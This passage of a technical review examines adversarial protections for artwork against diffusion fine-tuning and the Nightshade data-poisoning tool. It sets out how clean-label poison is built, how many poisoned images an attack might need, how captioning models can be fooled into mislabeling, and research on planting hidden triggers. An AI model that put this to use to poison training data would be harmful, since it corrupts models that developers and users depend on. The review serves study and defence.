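Part of the explanation is that a denoiser learns whatever lies beneath the Gaussian noise, including the trace of the perturbation in a protected picture. Similar traces appear throughout the training set, always under the same caption, so the model can lower its error by learning to associate the caption with this pattern. When the copier later uses the caption in a prompt, the denoiser treats the pattern as part of the picture and leaves it in at every step, and the decoder turns it into visible texture.

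Liu, Chen and Sun, two of whom also worked on MetaCloak, studied in *Investigating and Defending Shortcut Learning in Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) why the model attaches the pattern to the caption's rare word. Shortcut learning means that a network learns an easy feature that reduces its training error instead of the feature its trainer intended. The paper's hypothesis is that the protected picture's internal representation no longer matches its caption. The caption says "a photo of sks person", but the representation looks more like noise than like a person. Because the model has already learned "person" well and "sks" hardly at all, it learns to associate the mismatch with "sks". An artist's name would play the same role if the model had learned little about it beforehand.

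DreamBooth's second loss term probably strengthens the effect, because it keeps the meaning of "person" or "painting" stable and leaves the rare word's meaning as the easiest to change.

The team supports the hypothesis with two experiments. In one, they asked CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to choose between the labels "noise" and "person" for protected portraits. CLIP's reading of the portraits had shifted far from their original meaning. In the other, they fine-tuned a generator on photos protected with Anti-DreamBooth and prompted it with the rare word alone. The generator produced the noisy pattern rather than the person's face.

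The second experiment is more convincing because it directly tests what the word has come to mean. The first shows a mismatch in CLIP's representation but only suggests one in the latents, because CLIP isn't the generator's image encoder. Not every protection causes such a mismatch, since automatic captioning still worked on pictures treated with Glaze.

Measurements on four people fit this difference between tools. On a scale where higher means a closer match to the real face, models trained on clean photos scored 0.27. Anti-DreamBooth lowered the score to −0.04, but Glaze, whose noise targets style, lowered it only to 0.25. Liu and colleagues also used their account to develop a way for copiers to counter the noise. The training captions name the noise separately, so that the model doesn't learn it as part of the rare word's meaning.

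### Attacking only part of the denoiser

If the damage comes from a false link between a word and a pattern, a tool may not need to simulate training the whole denoiser when it computes the noise. Two methods from 2025 train only a small part of it.

*StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) concentrates on the cross-attention layers, of which Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16. To find the layers that respond most to style, the researchers combined five objects with 30 artists' names in prompts such as "a dog in the style of Claude Monet". They measured how strongly each layer responded to the artist's name and to the object, and checked the result against a separate model that describes style. Layers near the middle of the network responded more to the names. StyleProtect fine-tunes only the four layers with the largest difference between the two responses, while updating the noise to disrupt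 those layers.

The results on paintings are weak. The team used three to five pictures by each of the 30 artists and compared the generated images with the originals on a style similarity score, where a lower score means better protection.

| Protection | Style similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.47 |
| Glaze | 0.36 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.32 |
| Mist | 0.24 |
| StyleProtect | 0.23 |

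StyleProtect has the best score, but three of the other tools appear to have made the imitations closer to the artist than no protection at all. That is hard to believe and suggests that either the score or the unprotected imitations were unreliable. The effect was much clearer on five animation styles, where similarity fell from 0.44 to 0.25. The choice of layers seems to matter little, since training only the most style-sensitive layer gave 0.25 on the paintings and training five middle layers gave 0.24. Tang and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

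Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, target the middle block of the U-Net, whose features researchers call the "h-space". Earlier work had found that moving these features in particular directions changes meaningful properties of an image, such as a person's facial appearance. The team's method, HAAD, trains only this block while computing the noise. A smaller version, HAAD-KV, trains only the block's cross-attention keys and values, the numbers that determine which words a position in the image responds to and what information it takes from them. HAAD-KV updates 5 million parameters, compared with 97 million for HAAD.

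The tests used a noise budget of 4/255, half of AdvDM's default. The copier used DreamBooth with LoRA on the work of 10 artists, with 20 paintings each. The similarity between generated and original pictures was 64.5 without protection, 61.1 with AdvDM and 58.3 with HAAD-KV. CAAT, an older tool that trains all the cross-attention layers, reached 58.6, so HAAD-KV's smaller target saves computation more than it adds protection. On faces, 10% of the images had no detectable face with HAAD-KV, compared with 0.5% without protection, so most imitations at this budget were still recognizably portraits.

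HAAD-KV provides further evidence for the shortcut account. Xu and colleagues mapped which parts of a generated portrait responded to the word "sks". After training on clean photos, the response was concentrated on the face. With HAAD-KV, it was faint and scattered over the neck, shoulders and background, as one would expect if the word no longer stood for a person.

### StyleGuard: changing the statistics of a style

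StyleGuard keeps the alternating rehearsal but adds a loss designed for art. Research on style transfer had found that the mean and variance of a network's features carry much of an image's style. These statistics ignore position. A row of values 1, 3, 1, 3 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and so does 3, 3, 1, 1. Li and colleagues therefore expected changes to them to survive cropping and resizing better than Mist's changes, which match a target position by position. The style loss is

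$$\|\mu_p-\mu_t\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_p-\sigma_t\|_2^2 - \|\mu_p-\mu_c\|_2^2 - \|\sigma_p-\sigma_c\|_2^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stand for the mean and variance, and the subscripts mark the protected picture ($p$), a target picture from a different art movement ($t$) and the clean original ($c$). Making this small moves the picture's statistics towards the target's and away from the original's. StyleGuard averages the loss over several image encoders, including two CLIP models, so that the noise doesn't depend on one of them.

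The method has two other losses. One raises the denoiser's prediction error, as in Anti-DreamBooth. The other raises the error of upscaling and noise-removal models, to counter copiers who add Gaussian noise to a protected picture and then rebuild it with an upscaler.

Li and colleagues tested 40 artists from WikiArt, with 10 training pictures each and a noise budget of 8/255. They compared images from a model trained on protected pictures with images from one trained on clean pictures. Precision is the share of the first model's images that are close to the second model's, so a protection should lower it. The last two columns show results when a copier applies noise and an upscaler to the protected pictures before training, using a different upscaler from the one StyleGuard trained against.

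| Protection | FID | Precision | FID after upscaling | Precision after upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 0.60 | 237 | 0.60 |
| Mist | 383 | 0.00 | 257 | 0.45 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 327 | 0.05 | 293 | 0.50 |
| MetaCloak | 382 | 0.05 | 295 | 0.40 |
| StyleGuard, denoiser loss only | 348 | 0.03 | 311 | 0.20 |
| StyleGuard, denoiser and style losses | 389 | 0.01 | 376 | 0.10 |
| StyleGuard, all three losses | 429 | 0.00 | 402 | 0.00 |

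The style loss accounts for most of StyleGuard's improvement against upscaling, raising the FID from 311 to 376. The loss written for upscalers adds another 26 points. Changing a picture's broad statistics seems to leave the copier's tools less to repair. The procedure takes about 20 minutes per picture. Five people also compared images by eye and favoured the same ranking when the copier had cleaned the pictures, but each judged only ten pairs per condition.

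Li and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGuard is less effective against commercial upscalers and LoRA. When they processed protected Van Gogh paintings with Finegrain, an online enhancer, the imitations came closer to his style but were still worse than those made from clean paintings. With LoRA on Stable Diffusion 2.1, precision was 0.16 for protected pictures and 0.75 for unprotected ones. On the larger SDXL model, LoRA's precision for protected pictures was 0.00, so the weakness depends on the base model as well as the training method.

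The MetaCloak team also found LoRA harder to disrupt than full fine-tuning, and guessed that a model with fewer trainable parameters is less likely to overfit to the noise. But Van Le and colleagues found that Anti-DreamBooth disrupted both about equally, leaving no detectable face in 64% of generated images when the copier used LoRA and 63% under full fine-tuning.

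## Nightshade: corrupting what a new base model learns about a word

Nightshade is a data poisoning tool. Its users plant misleading examples in data that they expect someone else to train on, to corrupt what a model learns about a word. If enough poisoned pictures of dogs enter a base model's training data, the model may draw something else for everyone who asks it for a dog. Nightshade does little for any one artist, whereas Glaze, Mist and the tools against fine-tuning protect the pictures of whoever uses them.

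According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the University of Chicago team behind Glaze said it released Nightshade to deter training on unlicensed images, by making it expensive enough that licensing became a realistic alternative. The tool can't affect existing datasets. Shan confirmed to Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that it works only on images that artists treat before posting and that a company scrapes later. An artist worried about someone fine-tuning on their work would still need Glaze. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* recommends running Nightshade first when using both, and warns that the two interfere with each other somewhat.

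### Making a poisoned picture

The crudest way to poison the word "dog" is to post pictures of cats with the caption "dog". This is called a dirty-label attack, and a program that checks whether pictures match their captions can catch it. Nightshade is a clean-label attack, in which a picture of a dog is correctly captioned "dog", but the features the generator extracts from the picture resemble those of a cat.

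To poison a concept $C$ with a wrong target $A$, Shan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take a large collection of captioned images and use a text encoder to rank the captions by how close they are to $C$. From the top 5,000 they draw a random sample. This leaves out pictures in which the dog is incidental, such as a street scene with a dog in one corner.
2. They ask an existing generator for "a photo of $A$" and collect the results as target images.
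3. They pair each picture from the first step with a target image and search for noise that brings their features in the surrogate model together.

The search works much as it does in Glaze, with a slightly looser LPIPS limit of 0.07. Processing a picture took an average of 94 seconds on a graphics card.

The main difference is that Nightshade's target is an unrelated picture of a cat rather than a restyled copy of the same picture, because it needs to change what the model associates with the word "dog". Nightshade uses generated target images because real photos of cats vary a lot in pose, lighting and background. Generated images tend to show typical cats, so the model learns roughly the same thing from each poisoned picture.

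The released software handles one concept per picture. It suggests a tag, such as "car", and the user corrects it if necessary. The guide recommends putting the tag in the caption or the alt text (the description that a web page attaches to an image). It also advises against saying publicly that an image contains Nightshade, since a company could then filter the image out.

### Why a small number of pictures might be enough

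Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set, which for a dataset of 5 billion images would be an infeasible billion pictures. Shan and colleagues argue that an attack on one word only has to compete with the other pictures of that thing, not with the whole dataset. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of about 600 million images used to train Stable Diffusion. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000.

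A poisoned picture can also have more influence than a clean one. If a model already draws dogs well, another ordinary dog picture produces a small error and hardly changes the weights, and different dog pictures change them in somewhat different directions. A picture with a cat's features and the caption "dog" produces a large error, and other pictures poisoned the same way push the weights in the same direction. If one poisoned picture moved the word's learned meaning 50 times as far as a clean one, two of them would offset a hundred clean ones. The advantage would shrink during training, because clean pictures produce larger errors once the learned meaning has moved away from them.

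### The 2023 experiments

The team tested attacks on 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles in four models. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and the team trained them further on 100,000 clean images (50,000 according to the paper's appendix) mixed with poisoned ones. An attack succeeded when CLIP or human judges found that a generated picture no longer showed what the prompt asked for.

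With 50 poisoned images per concept, the success rate was 70–80%, and with 200 it was above 84%. An attack using plain mislabelled pictures needed at least five times as many images. Some of the model's pictures that still counted as correct were badly drawn, including a dog with six legs. Human reviewers judged only 40% of the pictures counted as correct to be usable after 25 poisoned images, and 20% after 50.

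The attack still succeeded 84% of the time after the team trained a poisoned model on another 200,000 clean images. When the surrogate model differed from the model being trained, an attack with 200 poisoned images still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

These results come from further training on 100,000 images, a setting that favours the attack. A word that appears with 0.04% of images would have about 40 clean pictures in that set, and 100 poisoned ones would outnumber them. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) accordingly lists Nightshade among attacks on the fine-tuning stage. Developers do update base models by training them further, so the setting isn't artificial, but a much larger dataset would dilute the poison.

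When Shan and colleagues added clean images of a concept and its close relatives to the training data of the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images they needed rose in proportion, at about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, a word with 240,000 related images would take 4,800 poisoned images. In a dataset of 5 billion images with the same proportions, the word would have 2 million related images and the attack would take 40,000 poisoned ones, all aimed at the same wrong target. This is far more than the "fewer than 100" for which Nightshade became known, though still a tiny part of the dataset. The 2% figure comes from a much smaller model and dataset, so it could be higher or lower at full scale.

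There is some evidence that a very small amount of poison can affect a model trained on a large dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), researchers poisoned 1,000 of the 400 million images used to train a CLIP-type model. In 60% of cases, this changed how the model classified one chosen picture. The result supports Nightshade only indirectly, because changing how a model classifies a single picture is a much narrower goal than changing what a generator draws for a common word.

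### How the damage spreads

A text encoder gives related words similar vectors. The denoiser receives these vectors through cross-attention, so when training changes its response to "dog", its response to "puppy" changes too. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise attributes this spread between related concepts to structure they share inside the model.

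Shan and colleagues measured this by poisoning one concept and testing about 2,000 others, grouped by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 poisoned images | Success with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
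| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The 300 poisoned pictures spoiled about 18 neighbouring concepts almost as thoroughly as their target, and left nearly all others unaffected. A user can't easily get around the damage by choosing a synonym. Even prompts without a similar word can be affected. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of dragons and imitations of Michael Whelan, who paints in that genre.

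The team then poisoned many unrelated concepts in SDXL at once. The model's FID rose from 15 when clean to about 40 with 250 poisoned concepts and 47 with 500. Pure random noise would score 49. At that point the model drew badly for any prompt. Later researchers have named this collapse "implosion" and attribute it to conflicting training data about how words and images match. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats it as a built-in instability and looks for ways to prevent it, so that an attacker can plant many hidden triggers in a model that otherwise works normally.

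Collapse takes many more poisoned pictures than damage to a single word. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each would take 25,000 pictures, a fifth of the total if the developer added 100,000 clean ones. Older poisoning attacks required about the same share.

### Filters and machine-written captions

Shan and colleagues tested several defences that a developer might use. Removing the pictures with the highest training loss left enough poisoned ones for the attack to work, and risked discarding the unusual clean pictures from which a model learns new things. Checking whether captions match their pictures worked well against mislabelled images but poorly against Nightshade's. Replacing all the captions with ones written by BLIP, an automatic captioning model, lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%, because BLIP still captioned a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog.

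The last test matters most today, since machine-written captions have become normal. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. Three had no usable documentation of their training data or captions. Among the rest, every model from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (2023) onward used captions written by a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text. These captions replace the alt text that Nightshade's guide asks artists to supply, but that may not hurt the attack, which needs a caption that names what the picture appears to show. An artist might title a picture of a dog "Sunday morning", while a captioning model would mention the dog.

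Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's developers, agree that new captions don't stop Nightshade. But they write that clean-label poison computed for one model is likely to have little effect on others, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% reported in the earlier paper. If they are right, Nightshade's main weakness is its reliance on a surrogate model rather than its vulnerability to new captions.

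They instead attack the captioning model. For example, they add noise to a picture of a statue so that the model describes a cat, and the developer's own software produces a mislabelled training example. With a noise limit of 16/255, this worked on three open captioning models in 71–93% of cases. Because the error is in the caption, the poison doesn't depend on the generator's design. After training on such pairs, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 95% of prompts for the poisoned concepts, and FLUX, which uses a diffusion transformer, failed on 99%.

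In these tests, poison made up a quarter of the 12,500 training pairs, and every poisoned picture had already fooled the captioning model. A model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned, failed 97% of the time. That is stronger evidence, but a web scrape would contain far less poison.

This version also led to a series of defences and countermeasures. Compressing pictures as JPEG files before captioning reduced the rate of wrong captions to zero. When the team designed the noise to survive compression, the rate went back up to 89%. A cleaning method called DiffPure then cut it to 1.7%, but it blurred the pictures so much that more than a quarter of the data fell below the usual quality threshold for captions. DiffPure also took 26 days to process 50,000 images on one graphics card. At that speed, 500 million images would take 10,000 such cards 26 days.

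Other common ways of preparing data probably matter less. Deduplication removes repeated images, so a poisoned picture reposted a thousand times may count only once, but it wouldn't remove different pictures by different artists. It also removes clean duplicates, which slightly helps the attack. Larger datasets help the developer only if the number of clean pictures of a concept grows faster than the number of poisoned ones. A developer who licenses a collection made before 2023 avoids Nightshade completely, though licensing is what Nightshade's makers wanted developers to do. LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's noise, is a more direct threat.

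### Has Nightshade affected a real generator?

There appears to be no public report of Nightshade damaging a deployed generator, and no one seems to have independently repeated the original experiments at a comparable scale. Judging by downloads, the tool is widely used. Ben Zhao, one of its developers, put the number of users in the hundreds of thousands in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art*, and the University of Cambridge later reported almost nine million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade together. These figures don't show how many poisoned pictures are online, how many a company has scraped, or how they are divided among concepts. Ten million pictures spread evenly over 20,000 words would be 500 per word, well short of the 4,800 estimated above.

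According to The Decoder, Xe Iaso, who makes software that blocks AI companies' web crawlers, thinks the tools barely affect huge datasets and waste more resources than they save. heise online's *Like peeing in the sea* points out that Iaso has a commercial interest in another approach, but also doubts that Nightshade works if only a few artists use it. The comparison with the sea leaves out the main argument for Nightshade, which is that a single word has far fewer training images than the whole dataset. Iaso is still right that participation matters, and nobody has shown that enough artists take part.

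Outsiders would have trouble detecting an effect even if there were one. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the poisoned pictures in it. They also have no clean copy of the same model for comparison. If a new version draws violins worse than the old one, the cause may be poison or a change the developer made to the captions, the encoder or the mix of data. A badly poisoned model would probably never reach the public, because the developer would notice that prompts for dogs produced cats and go back to an earlier version or remove the suspect images.

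Nightshade has not stopped newer generators from drawing dogs and cars on request, but it may have had smaller effects on less common words. To look for them, someone would need to know which wrong target the software assigns to each tag, and then check whether a new model's mistakes lean towards those targets more often than an older model's did. Cat-like features in pictures of dogs, along with errors that match the assigned targets for many other tags, would be hard to explain by chance.

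Even that test would not detect the effect Nightshade's developers say they want. If a company pays for filters and recaptioning because it fears poisoned images, its generator will look normal and the cost will appear only in its accounts.

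## When the copier uses another model or training method

In early 2023, nearly all copiers used Stable Diffusion, but they can now choose from many more generators. Noise computed on one generator may fail on another because its image encoder or denoiser is different. The noise may also fail on the same generator if the copier uses a different training method.

### How the models differ

The table compares six generators, each with at least one version that copiers can download. The FLUX models come from Black Forest Labs, whose founders had worked on Stable Diffusion.

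| Model | Year | Image encoder | Latent channels | Denoiser | What the denoiser predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | Original | 4 | U-Net | Noise |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | Same as 1.5 | 4 | U-Net | Noise, or a mix of noise and picture |
| SDXL | 2023 | Retrained | 4 | Larger U-Net | Noise |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | New | 16 | Diffusion transformer | Direction from noise to picture |
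| FLUX.1 | 2024 | New | 16 | Diffusion transformer | Direction from noise to picture |
| FLUX.2 | 2025 | New | 32 | Diffusion transformer | Direction from noise to picture |

The change between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 affects other tools too. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as a hard test for detectors trained on older models' pictures, partly because it uses a transformer. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026), a method for suppressing an artist's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed changes before it worked on FLUX.

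A new encoder is the most direct threat to encoder noise such as that of Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard. In the earlier toy example, the noise raised one latent value by 0.30 because the change to each of the 192 colour values matched the sign of its encoder weight. Suppose the copier's encoder has weights of the same size, but only 144 of them have the same sign as before. The changes to the other 48 colour values now lower the latent value, so the total shift falls to 0.15. If only 96 signs match, as expected by chance, the shift is zero. Noise aimed at the denoiser has the same problem because it must also pass through the encoder.

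Newer encoders don't seem to be much less sensitive to small changes. In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the most that an encoder's average output can move for a given change in the picture. The estimates were 0.67 for the first Stable Diffusion encoder, 0.86 for SDXL's and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 3's. If noise made for an older encoder fails on a newer one, the more likely reason is that it changes the picture in the wrong directions for that encoder.

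A developer can also deliberately make an encoder less sensitive to adversarial noise. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes a retrained encoder that reconstructed pictures protected with PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze better than the standard one did, and edits of those pictures also kept more of their quality. When Shan and colleagues tested a retrained encoder against Glaze, it ruined the imitations. The newer result suggests that retraining doesn't have to reduce quality in this way, although for Glaze it covers editing and not training on an artist's work.

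The number of latent channels changes how much detail the encoder can keep. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, 4 channels give 16,384 latent values (one for every 48 colour values in the picture), 16 give 65,536 (one for every 12) and 32 give 131,072 (one for every 6). A larger latent may preserve more of the noise, but it also preserves more of the original picture, which the noise has to override. It is hard to predict which effect is stronger.

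The change in what the denoiser predicts probably matters least. In flow matching, the noisy latent is $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the direction $z_0 - \epsilon$. Substituting for $z_0$ gives

$$z_0 - \epsilon = \frac{z_t - \epsilon}{1-t}$$

The network already has $z_t$, so predicting the direction amounts to predicting the noise. The error in the direction is $1/(1-t)$ times the error in the noise, which makes it twice as large at $t = 0.5$ and ten times as large at $t = 0.9$. Flow matching therefore changes the weight of each step, but a picture that makes a network predict the noise wrongly would also make it predict the direction wrongly. No experiment has isolated the effect of flow matching, because every flow-matching model in the table also has a new encoder and a transformer.

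### An ordinary training script weakened Glaze

The copier's training method matters even if the model stays the same. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, split the gradient that drives fine-tuning into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L = 2\,J_\theta^{\top} r$$

Here $r$ is the denoiser's error on a protected picture, the predicted noise minus the true noise, and $J_\theta$ measures how each trained weight affects the prediction. Training a LoRA instead of the whole denoiser changes $J_\theta$ but not the initial $r$, while using a different base model changes both. The protective noise should therefore survive a new training method more easily than a new model.

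A new training method alone can weaken a protection such as Glaze. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a standard script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They chose the settings that gave the best imitations of unprotected art, which were 2,000 training steps on batches of four pictures. The script was not designed to defeat protections, but Glaze still protected much less than its developers had reported.

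The script that Glaze's developers used trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 2.1. It also used DreamBooth, and the batch size of 32 given in the Glaze paper is poorly suited to training sets of at most 34 pictures. The developers' script failed to imitate Glaze-treated work by the contemporary artist Stas Voloshin, while the standard script produced much better imitations. In a larger user study with ten artists, raters judging style preferred the imitation made from Glaze-treated pictures over one made from untreated pictures 30.8% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no protection, and the Glaze team's own results implied a rate of at most 10%.

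Both versions share the same encoder, so the difference must come from what the denoiser learned from the pictures. Hönig and colleagues did not vary the base model, the code library and the settings separately, so it is unclear which mattered most. They think the older base model may be the main reason the developers' script also imitated unprotected art badly.

Other tests of new training methods give mixed results. In *DLADiff*, Jia, Miao and colleagues (2025) computed noise for photos of faces while simulating DreamBooth, then trained with LoRA. The table shows how many generated images had a detectable face and how closely the faces matched the real person.

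| Protection | Images with a detectable face | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.43 |
| Mist | 99% | 0.39 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 78% | 0.28 |
| DLADiff | 73% | 0.20 |

Anti-DreamBooth and DLADiff still made the portraits less like their subjects, but most images showed a recognizable face. Mist did almost nothing.

Copiers may also start from a modified version of Stable Diffusion that another user has shared. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (2024) tested two of these, one with an added LoRA for manga and one for oil painting. Noise computed on the original model remained effective on both. Such a LoRA does not change the encoder, so this is one of the easier kinds of transfer.

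### Transfer between models that share an encoder

Many studies, including the one on QRShield, test transfer only between early versions of Stable Diffusion, so they mainly show what happens when the denoiser changes.

Li and colleagues made noise with one version of Stable Diffusion (1.4, 1.5 or 2.1), tested it on another, and compared the resulting FID with the FID on the version it was made with. When they switched between version 2.1 and an earlier one, Anti-DreamBooth kept 74–77% of its FID and their own method, StyleGuard, kept 89–93%. They attribute StyleGuard's advantage to its style loss, which doesn't depend on the denoiser's weights.

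These percentages make Anti-DreamBooth look better than it was, because even unprotected pictures had an FID of 234 in the team's main experiment. At 74% of its value, Anti-DreamBooth's score of 327 would be 242, barely higher than with no protection. StyleGuard's 429 would still be about 380 at 89%. Noise that depends on one denoiser can therefore lose most of its effect on a closely related model, whereas QRShield's encoder noise kept nearly all of its effect across the same three versions.

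When Jia and colleagues computed Anti-DreamBooth noise on version 2.1 and trained on version 1.5, 61% of the generated images had a detectable face, compared with 68% and 85% for two photo collections when they also trained on version 2.1. The noise appeared to work better on the model it wasn't made for. But they give no result for unprotected photos on version 1.5, so the older model may produce worse portraits even without the noise.

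The most detailed figures are for editing. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) computed six kinds of noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then edited the protected pictures with versions 1.5 and 2.0 without first trying to remove the noise. The 2,100 tasks involved inpainting, which means redrawing part of a picture, and the pictures showed celebrities, objects and animals. The table compares these edits with edits of the unprotected originals. A higher FID or a lower fidelity means the noise disrupted the edit more.

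| Protection | FID on 1.5 | FID on 2.0 | Fidelity on 1.5 (decibels) | Fidelity on 2.0 (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 56.1 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 67.4 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 45.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 67.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 15.7 |

All six methods still disrupted editing on version 2.0. By comparison, compressing an unprotected picture as a JPEG file before editing gave an FID of about 14 or 15 and a fidelity of about 22 decibels. The FID for AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, which were designed for inpainting, fell by about 14% on version 2.0. For PhotoGuard and Mist it fell by only 3–5%, which makes sense because their noise targets the encoder.

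This is not a hard test of transfer, although Zhao and colleagues call it strict. Version 2.1 was developed from version 2.0, and both kept the encoder of version 1.5. The team also used a noise budget of 16/255, which they consider the upper limit of realistic use. At 8/255, the FIDs on version 1.5 fell to between 33 and 43, and the team did not test that budget on version 2.0.

### Fine-tuning on SDXL

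SDXL is a harder test because it has a retrained encoder. Park and colleagues protected photos of ten people with noise computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a budget of 12/255, then used LoRA to train three base models on the protected photos. They multiplied the share of generated images with a detectable face by the similarity of those faces to the person, so a lower score means better protection.

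| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| ACE | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| CAAT | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| AdvDM | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| PDM | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The five older tools gave no protection on SDXL, even PhotoGuard, which had cut the score by more than half on both earlier models. SDXL replaced the encoder, the text encoders and the denoiser, but PhotoGuard's noise depends only on the encoder, so the new encoder is the most likely reason it failed. SDXL also produced the best likenesses from unprotected photos, which gives copiers a reason to move to newer models even if they don't know about protections.

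PDM, the team's own tool, cut the score by 83% on the first two models and by 30% on SDXL. It pushes the denoiser's errors on all protected pictures in one shared direction instead of only making them larger. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, noise designed only to enlarge the errors produced larger ones than noise with a shared direction, but it protected faces far less, with a score of 0.35 compared with 0.07. The model seems to learn a consistent error better than a large but varied one. PDM also trains on randomly compressed, resized and noisy pictures, which may help its noise work on models not used in its training. Park and colleagues tested SDXL only with faces, so this partial success may not apply to art.

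The LoRA tests by Li and colleagues had very different results on SDXL. A higher FID or a lower precision again means more disruption.

| Protection | FID on 2.1 | Precision on 2.1 | FID on SDXL | Precision on SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 0.75 | 216 | 0.72 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 285 | 0.45 | 366 | 0.28 |
| MetaCloak | 321 | 0.28 | 436 | 0.22 |
| SimAC | 376 | 0.20 | 446 | 0.12 |
| StyleGuard | 367 | 0.16 | 464 | 0.00 |

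StyleGuard used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 as its surrogate models, but its noise surprisingly worked better on a model with a different encoder than on one with the same encoder. Anti-DreamBooth also did surprisingly well on the model where Park and colleagues found it useless.

Different measurements may explain part of the conflict. Park and colleagues measured whether the generated image still showed the right person, and a face can remain recognizable under texture that would score as strong protection on FID and precision. But this doesn't explain why the noise would do more damage on SDXL than on version 2.1. Neither study had people judge imitations made with SDXL.

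There is some indirect evidence that older noise still affects art on SDXL. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) built a program that predicts how well an artwork will be protected before anyone trains a model on it. A score of 0 means the imitation is as good as one made from the unprotected picture, and a score of 1 means it is no better than the base model could do without the artwork. They developed the program using LoRAs trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1, then applied it to LoRAs trained on SDXL after adjusting for the general level of protection there.

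On one measure of style, the program's typical error on SDXL was 0.165, compared with 0.211 for guessing the average every time. This suggests that the noise had some effect on SDXL, because otherwise the scores should vary mostly by chance and the program should have little to predict. On a second measure of style, however, the program's error was 0.226, only slightly below the 0.242 for guessing the average. These errors don't measure how high the average protection was, so they can't settle the disagreement.

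According to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's developers promised in the release notes for version 2.0 "significantly improved robustness" against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL, especially for art with smooth surfaces such as cartoons. In a later note on versions 2.0 and 2.1, the Glaze team discusses attempts to clean protected pictures but gives no results for training on SDXL. Hönig and colleagues tested version 2.0 on Voloshin's cartoon-like work, but they were testing whether cleaning could still defeat it, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Li and colleagues left Glaze out of their LoRA tests, and Park and colleagues did not test it at all.

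### Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and later models

There seems to be no published test of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 or FLUX.2 on an artist's pictures that carry noise from an older surrogate model. In separate papers from November 2026, Park and colleagues write that transfer to newer denoisers "remains open", and Kang and colleagues ask whether their findings would hold for protections designed for FLUX and Qwen-Image, another transformer-based generator.

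The closest evidence comes from image editors. Zhao and colleagues tested Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro on pictures protected with noise computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report that all five edited the protected pictures about as well as clean ones. In one example, the editors moved a kitten indoors and sat it on a table. This evidence is weaker than their figures for Stable Diffusion because it consists of example pictures without measurements. Still, since all five systems gave the same result, noise computed on the older model is unlikely to have a strong effect on modern editors.

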